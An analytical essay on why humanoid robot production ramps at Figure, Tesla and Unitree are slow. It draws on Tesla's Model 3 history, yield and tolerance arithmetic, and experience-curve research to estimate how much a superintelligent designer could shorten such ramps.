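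A careful designer could probably have foreseen this, since makers of industrial robots have struggled with cables in moving wrists for decades. A test rig could also have found a weak cable. If the wrist bends four times for each part, 90,000 parts mean 360,000 bends, which a rig bending the cable once a second would complete in 100 hours. The rig would need to bend the cable to the right curve at the right temperature, but both can be worked out from the robot's design and its job.

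Foresight would have given Figure a list of weak points, but the months at BMW showed which one mattered most. Figure may also have known about the risk and accepted it, since a quickly developed forearm that sometimes fails can be a sensible choice for a prototype like Figure 02.

Figure learned another lesson at BMW that was harder to get from the drawings. It had to build calibration tools so that robots made to the same design would perform the same way. A team can't measure how much its robots differ until it has several.

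### Optimus and its hand

Tesla has repeatedly missed its production targets for Optimus. Most of the targets below come from Tangermann (2026), *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot*. The plan for 5,000 and then 50,000 robots comes from the investor site Longport, a weaker source.

| Date of the target | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | One or two thousand robots at work in Tesla's factories by 2025 | Almost certainly missed |
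| January 2025 | About 10,000 built in 2025 | Missed by a wide margin |
| 2025 | 5,000 in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026 | Musk reportedly dropped the 2025 target, mainly because of the hand |
| 2026 | More than 1,000 a week by the end of the year | Several hundred a week in August |
| October 2026 | 20,000 a week after at least a year | Open |

Tesla doesn't publish how many robots it builds, so the outcomes are partly inferred. But it made a few dozen robots a week in the spring of 2026, so it can't have made 10,000 the year before.

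Tesla cleared the old car lines out of its Fremont factory in 46 days, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026). Debugging the new line will take much longer. Tesla still has to sort out about 10,000 components and production parts, according to the same article.

ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) reproduces Tesla's claim that the first robots off the line show its process is "suitable for a commercial product." Tesla also says it will keep changing the hardware and the process. Both can be true, since a line can make robots consistently even if the robots wear out too soon. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports that Tesla's table of factories lists Fremont as in "initial ramp" and its Texas robot plant as under construction.

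At Tesla's annual meeting in December 2026, Musk said he expected the company to be making a useful robot at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, and that making Optimus in volume was much harder than building prototypes (MarketBeat, *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage*). He also said Tesla makes nearly all of the production equipment itself, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026). Tesla therefore doesn't have to wait for outside suppliers, but the machines on its production line are also first versions, with faults of their own.

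Lambert reports that Musk told investors the robot's fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects yet survive constant wear, and that a robot can't heal as skin does. A robot that grips something every ten seconds for 20 hours a day makes 216,000 grips in a 30-day month. If each grip rubs a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre off the fingertip, the fingertip loses more than 2 mm in that month. Nobody can calculate wear that finely in advance, because it depends on things like how sharp the edges of the metal parts are.

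Tesla's planned replaceable glove makes the exact number much less important. A superintelligent designer might have started with the glove, since people have long solved the same problem with work gloves. The order in which Tesla tried things is therefore weak evidence that a hand needs several generations.

Most of the Optimus robots stay inside Tesla for testing and data collection, and do simple, repetitive tasks. A person remotely controlled the one that handed out snacks at a conference in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts Tesla's Optimus Robot Will Wash, Dry and Put Away*. The robots still wear out their gears and fingertips, so Tesla can learn about durability from them before the AI is finished.

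### Makers with a different record

Unitree, a Hangzhou company that started with four-legged robots, has sold humanoids for much longer. *Tesla Aktie*, a German article for investors, notes that Tesla gives no unit numbers, while Chinese competitors such as Unitree already report revenue from humanoids. The table gives the months in which four companies showed their robots.

| Maker | Robots | Months between |
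|---|---|---|
| Unitree | H1 (August 2023), G1 (May 2024), R1 (July 2025), H2 (October 2025) | 9, 14, 3 |
| Figure | Figure 01 walking (October 2023), Figure 02 (August 2024), Figure 03 (October 2025) | 10, 14 |
| Boston Dynamics | Electric Atlas (April 2024), version for sale (January 2026) | 21 |
| Tesla | First prototypes (September 2022), second generation (December 2023), first production-quality robots (October 2026) | 15, 34 |

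Unitree looks fastest because its releases include robots of different sizes, not just successive versions of one machine. The H2 succeeded the H1 after 26 months. Among robots that replaced an earlier one, the gaps range from 10 to 34 months.

Unitree could sell thousands of robots early because it left out the hardest part, the hands. The basic G1 costs about $16,000 and has no working fingers. Most buyers are universities, software developers and entertainers, who seldom run a robot for 20 hours a day. The company has therefore learned a lot about building legs cheaply, but probably much less about how a hand holds up in a factory. A designer who wanted to sell many robots quickly could also leave out hands at first, if the early customers had something useful for the robots to do.

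### Why a new production line starts slowly

A production line needs every set of parts to fit together, not just the one set a prototype needs, and three kinds of problems make this difficult.

Small errors add up. Suppose ten parts sit in a row inside a forearm and each may be up to 0.05 mm too thick or too thin. In practice, the thickness of each part varies with a standard deviation of 0.0125 mm, so the standard deviation of the whole row is

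√10 × 0.0125 ≈ 0.04 mm.

If a forearm's row of ten parts may be off by 0.15 mm, about one forearm in 7,000 doesn't fit. Suppose five of the parts then come from moulds that make them 0.02 mm too thick on average. More than 99% of those parts still pass inspection, but one forearm in ten no longer fits. This can happen even when the drawing is correct, because a supplier may move the work from the more accurate machine that made the samples to a faster one that makes the rest.

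An AI that measured every part could pair thick ones with thin ones so that nearly every forearm fit. It could choose the pairs within seconds of getting the measurements, but the factory has to make the parts first.

Small failure rates multiply. If a robot goes through n steps and each succeeds with probability p, the share of robots that come out right the first time is

yield = pⁿ.

If building a robot takes 10,000 steps and each succeeds 99.99% of the time, only 37% of robots will be built without an error. Raising that yield to 90% requires each step to succeed 99.999% of the time. A team that builds 100 prototypes has a 1% chance of seeing a fault that affects one robot in 10,000. To have a 95% chance, it would have to build about 30,000 robots. Faults in a part that each robot contains many times, such as a screw, show up sooner.

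The slowest part then sets the speed of the line:

robots a week = the smallest of r₁, r₂, …, rₙ,

where each r is the number of robots a week that one station or supplier can support. Tesla had this trouble with Optimus in 2025, when The Information reported that nearly finished robots were waiting for hands and forearms. Making more bodies would only have made the pile bigger.

Factories find the problems on a production line one after another. Until the slowest station is fixed, the stations that wait on it for parts never run at full speed, so their faults stay hidden. Faults in a prototype hide one another in the same way. A team can look for the faults in every station at once by running each station separately with a stock of parts. Few companies order enough parts for that, since a design change may turn them into scrap, but a government in a hurry could.

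### The Model 3 in 2017 and 2018

In an earlier production ramp, Tesla delivered the first Model 3 cars in July 2017, and Musk planned to make 5,000 a week by the end of that year. According to its quarterly reports, Tesla reached that rate in the last week of June 2018, six months late.

| Quarter | Cars built | Average a week |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2017 | 260 | 20 |
| October–December 2017 | 2,425 | 187 |
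| January–March 2018 | 9,766 | 751 |
| April–June 2018 | 28,578 | 2,198 |
| July–September 2018 | 53,239 | 4,095 |
| October–December 2018 | 61,394 | 4,723 |

At the end of 2018, the quarterly average was still below 5,000 a week, so hitting the target for one week was easier than keeping it up.

The first bottleneck was a highly automated line in Nevada that packed battery cells into modules. Outside suppliers had built key parts of the first two of its four zones. Tesla had to take those zones over, redesign much of the machinery and rewrite the software. Until then, a car factory designed to make thousands of cars a week was making about 20 a week.

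Tesla installed a complicated network of conveyor belts to carry parts around its Fremont car factory, then tore it out. Musk said later that it hadn't worked. One robot had to lay fibreglass mats on top of the battery pack and kept failing to pick up the fluffy material. By Musk's account, Tesla spent time improving the robot before anybody asked what the mats were for. The battery engineers thought they reduced noise, and the noise engineers thought they were there in case of fire. The company recorded the sound in cars with and without the mats, heard no difference, and got rid of them.

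In April 2018 Musk wrote that Tesla had automated too much, that the mistake was his, and that "humans are underrated". Two months later the company added another assembly line under a large tent, with many more people and fewer robots.

A superintelligent engineer would probably have avoided some of these delays. Testing the mats took little more than a microphone and could have happened before anybody ordered the robot. General Motors had also spent heavily in the 1980s on automation that disappointed it, so the general risk was known. The battery line is harder to judge from outside. Its software could have run against a simulated line first, but simulation does badly with robots that handle soft or sticky materials.

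Tesla's Shanghai factory gives a rough idea of how much of the production ramp was spent learning. It began trial production of the same car in October 2019, and by early January 2020 Tesla said the line had shown that it could make more than 3,000 cars a week. Fremont had taken about ten months to get that far. So people who already knew what had gone wrong at Fremont needed perhaps a third as long.

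In some ways, this comparison overstates how much foresight helps. Tesla's claim was about the line's capacity, not its output over a full quarter, and it excluded battery packs, which Shanghai had only just begun to make. Still, the comparison suggests that physical work such as adjusting machines takes months of a production ramp, and that finding out what to adjust takes longer. The Shanghai team had learned from Fremont's failures. Optimists argue that a superintelligence could work out most of those lessons beforehand, but nobody has shown this for a new kind of product.

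### Experience curves

Economists describe this kind of learning with an experience curve, in which the cost of a product falls by a fixed share each time the total number ever made doubles. If C₁ is the cost of the first unit, the cost of unit x is

C(x) = C₁ × x^(−1/k),

where k is the number of doublings needed to halve the cost. Each doubling then cuts the cost by 1 − 2^(−1/k). Forethought collects values of k from earlier research. The last column applies them to a robot that costs $100,000 today, after ten more doublings, for example from 1,000 robots to about a million.

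| Sector | Doublings to halve the cost, k | Fall with each doubling | Robot after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% | $100–6,300 |
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% | $100–50,000 |
| Energy, farming | 2–10 | 7–29% | $3,100–50,000 |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% | $3,100–25,000 |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% | $9,900 |
| Robots, according to ARK Invest | 1 | 50% | $100 |

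Forethought also lists computer chips, where a fifth of a doubling was enough, but calls them an outlier. ARK, an investment firm that has backed Tesla for years, published no raw data behind its figure. A k of 1 can't hold for ten doublings of today's design, because the resulting $100 humanoid would cost less than its motors and metal. Forethought says there is no trustworthy figure for robots and guesses between one and five doublings.

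With k at 3, the robot's cost falls to a tenth, and with k at 10 it falls only to half. The curve describes cost, so it doesn't show how long the robot lasts. Factories often see faults fall along a similar curve, but a cheap robot can still have a bad tendon.

### Units, months or thought

An experience curve links cost to the number of units made, but it doesn't show that making more units lowers the cost. Costs may fall over time as other industries develop better machines. They may also fall because companies that sell more can pay for more engineers to think about the product. The cause matters here because a superintelligence can supply any amount of thought, but it can't make time pass faster and can make more units only by building more factories.

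Ordinary data hardly separate the three. Suppose total output doubles every D years. After t years there have been t/D doublings, so the cost is

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/(kD)).

With k at 3 and D at 2, the cost halves every six years, and a chart of cost against time looks as convincing as one of cost against units. Béla Nagy and colleagues, whose 2013 research is the source of most of Forethought's ranges, compared forecasts based on units with forecasts based on time for 62 technologies. The forecasts based on units were slightly more accurate.

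Wars help to separate the effects of experience and time on production costs, because governments order huge numbers of weapons whatever they cost. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer (2022) studied American production in the Second World War and attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to experience and the rest to the passage of time. The share attributed to time includes the effect of any thinking that engineers did regardless of output, so it is not a fixed delay for a superintelligence.

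Other research suggests that costs fall more through deliberate research than through production experience. Gavin Sinclair, Steven Klepper and Wesley Cohen (2000) found that cost reductions at a large chemical company came mostly from small changes that its researchers made to the process. The researchers worked hardest on products that the company expected to sell in large amounts, so costs fell as output rose, even though the researchers weren't learning from the output. If that is typical, a superintelligence would help a great deal, because it could study the first hundred robots as thoroughly as a human company studies its first million.

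The economists Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson (2013) followed an American car plant as it began producing new models. Defects per car fell by well over half in the first two months. When a second shift began, its defect rate started at roughly the level the first shift had reached. Most of what the plant had learned was therefore in its fixtures, settings and procedures, rather than in the skills of particular workers. A company can copy such knowledge to another factory, as Tesla did in Shanghai. An AI that runs every factory could copy it the same day, but only after one of them had built the defective cars needed to learn it.

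How much a more intelligent engineer could learn from each robot depends on what the factory measures. Suppose a glued joint in the neck fails in 2% of robots, and a new nozzle might cut that to 1%. If engineers record only whether the joint passes, they need about 2,300 robots with each nozzle to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That comparison takes 15 weeks at 300 robots a week, but less than two days at 20,000 a week.

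Suppose a camera measures the width of every line of glue, and the joint fails when the line is too narrow. If the widths follow a bell curve, the same improvement shifts the average by 0.27 standard deviations. About 210 robots with each nozzle are then enough for the comparison, which takes ten days at 300 robots a week. Each robot provides 11 times as much information. The engineers need to know that the width of the glue matters, and a superintelligence should be very good at finding that out from a mass of camera and force data.

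If each unit teaches m times as much, the factory needs only 1/m of the units to learn the same amount. When output doubles every D months, that saves

time saved = D × log₂ m.

Raising output from 300 Optimus robots a week to 20,000 a week within a year means doubling it about every two months. With m at 11, the formula gives a saving of seven months, so a one-year ramp would take about five. This assumes that only learning limits the ramp and that suppliers can speed up too. Even extremely good analysis has limited effect on a fast ramp, because learning 22 times as much from each robot instead of 11 saves only another two months.

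The formula does not work for faults that give no warning in any measurement. If such a fault appears in one robot in 10,000, it will appear about twice a week at a factory making 20,000 robots a week, but only about once every eight months at a factory making 300 a week, however intelligent the mind watching for it.
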